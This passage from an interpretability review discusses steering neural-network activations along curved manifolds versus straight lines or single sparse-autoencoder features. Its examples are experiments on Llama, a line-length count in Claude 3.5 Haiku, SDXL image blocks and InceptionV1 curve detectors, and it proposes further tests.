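Wurgaft and colleagues also compared steering along the curve with steering along a straight line between two averages, which is not the same as raising one SAE feature. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that steering with single SAE features often works poorly because each feature covers only a patch of a curved manifold, so raising it pushes the activations off the manifold. They offer this to explain earlier failures and did not test it. A comparison between steering with one feature and steering along the whole curve would bear most directly on the many-features view, but it is still missing.

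Two other experiments by Wurgaft and colleagues extend the result beyond familiar sequences. In one, the researchers assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave Llama the sequence of words from a random walk on the grid. The model's activations formed a curved sheet, and steering along one coordinate of the sheet changed the row of the predicted position but not its column. Describing the grid with two coordinates is much shorter than listing 25 separate positions, and it implies that row and column can be changed independently.

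The other experiment used a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. When the researchers moved the activations in a straight line between those for two car positions, the frames showed a blurred or ambiguous car that then jumped to its destination. When they moved the activations along the curve instead, the car climbed the hill smoothly. These frames are more informative than the 0.99 correlation between distances on the activation and output curves, because the researchers calculated the "output" probabilities for position from the activations.

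Other experiments also show that steering in a straight line can distort outputs. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), moving a language model's activations in a straight line to change the mean of its predicted distribution took the outputs far from any distribution with the intended standard deviation of 100. Following the fitted curve kept them much closer. But curved paths can also distort outputs. As the number of possible answers grew, the paths learned without labels in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) still reached the target but departed from the model's normal outputs on the way.

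### A count that the model uses but does not write

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so an intervention at layer 28 changes a quantity just before the model outputs it. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't manipulate intermediate quantities. The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku is an intermediate quantity, because the model never writes the count and uses it only to determine when to break a line.

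In one early layer, Gurnee and colleagues first deleted the subspace that contains the count. Compared with deleting a random subspace of the same size, this had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. Such a subspace could also hold unrelated features in superposition, but the researchers think this is less likely here because the count is nearly always present.

They then changed the count. In their test text, lines are at most 50 characters long, the current line has 42, and the next word, "aluminum", needs ten with its space and full stop. The model should therefore start a new line. The researchers replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count c:

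new activation = old activation − μ₄₂ + μ_c

The intervention covered three neighbouring early layers and the last two words of the text, and kept the two counts consistent. Changing only six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. A similar intervention on the number of characters remaining, which occupies two dimensions, also changed the prediction.

These experiments show more convincingly than experiments on the answer itself that later layers use the count, but they don't distinguish between many features and one continuous variable. Since the ten count features can rebuild these averages, a researcher could describe the same intervention as lowering some features and raising others. A better test to distinguish the two descriptions would be to raise just one count feature and check whether the model behaves as if the line had the corresponding length.

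### Steering inside a block of an image generator

If a block-sparse featurizer works as intended, moving within a block should vary one concept without spoiling the image. Fel and colleagues tested this on the image generator SDXL. They prompted it for a pretzel and ran four generation steps while holding the pretzel block at a chosen value. Different values gave different pretzels. For hats, men and coffee, they fitted a flexible grid to the activations within a block and generated an image for each grid point. Neighbouring points gave similar images, although the grid's axes had no clear meaning.

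The images suggest that the blocks have some influence and an orderly layout, but the researchers mostly illustrate this rather than measure it. They argue that the generated images stay natural because the steering stays in well-populated parts of the block, and that SAE directions could not follow the curved shape. Testing these claims would require image-quality scores and a comparison with SAE features steered at the same strength. It's also unclear whether a pretzel block is one variable, since its 16 dimensions could hold several separate features, such as shape, colour and salt.

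### Turning a curve inside InceptionV1

There seems to be no published experiment of this kind for orientation, the variable that started the dispute. The feature visualisations in *Curve Detectors* show what activates the units, but much less about what the units then cause. Fel and colleagues describe all their analysis before the SDXL experiments, including that of the curve block, as "purely statistical". Deleting the curve units would show whether later layers need them, but some harm is expected under either view.

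A better test would turn the curve in the activations and leave the image alone. Take a drawing with one arc at angle θ, and let x be the activation vector of mixed3b at the arc's position. If m(θ) is the curve block's contribution for that angle, the altered vector is

x′ = x − m(θ) + m(θ + δ)

where δ is the chosen turn. The researcher would set any negative entries to zero, as the ReLU does, and then compare the later layers' responses with their responses to a second drawing, in which the arc really has turned by δ. A random change of the same size would serve as a control.

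Circle detectors allow a particularly clear version of this test. Turning a whole circle about its centre changes nothing, so the test has to turn each arc in place. After a 180-degree turn, every arc faces away from the centre. The circle detectors should then stop responding, and any later evolute units, which detect outward-facing arcs, should respond. The turn is also easy to carry out without measuring each arc's angle first, because it reverses the sign of the block's odd harmonics and leaves the even ones unchanged.

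If later units responded as though the arcs had turned, the block would contain the orientation the network uses. If they still responded partly to the old orientation, some of the orientation information would have to lie outside the block. This is plausible because the second harmonic is weaker in the block than in the layer's raw response.

To compare the two readings, the researcher would also need to alter single units. Suppose the target is a curve at 54 degrees, midway between two detectors. Raising only the 36-degree unit's activation should make later layers respond as if to a curve at 36 degrees. If later layers respond almost the same way to real curves at 36 and 54 degrees, a list of ten features is precise enough to predict what the network does. If they respond differently, predicting what the network does requires the joint activity of several units, which a position on the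 loop describes.

The straight path from 0 to 108 degrees would complete the test. The many-features view predicts that, at the midpoint, later shape detectors would respond as they do to a drawing of two faint curves. If their responses instead matched neither that drawing nor any single curve, this would be the first direct sign that leaving the orientation loop disrupts the network.
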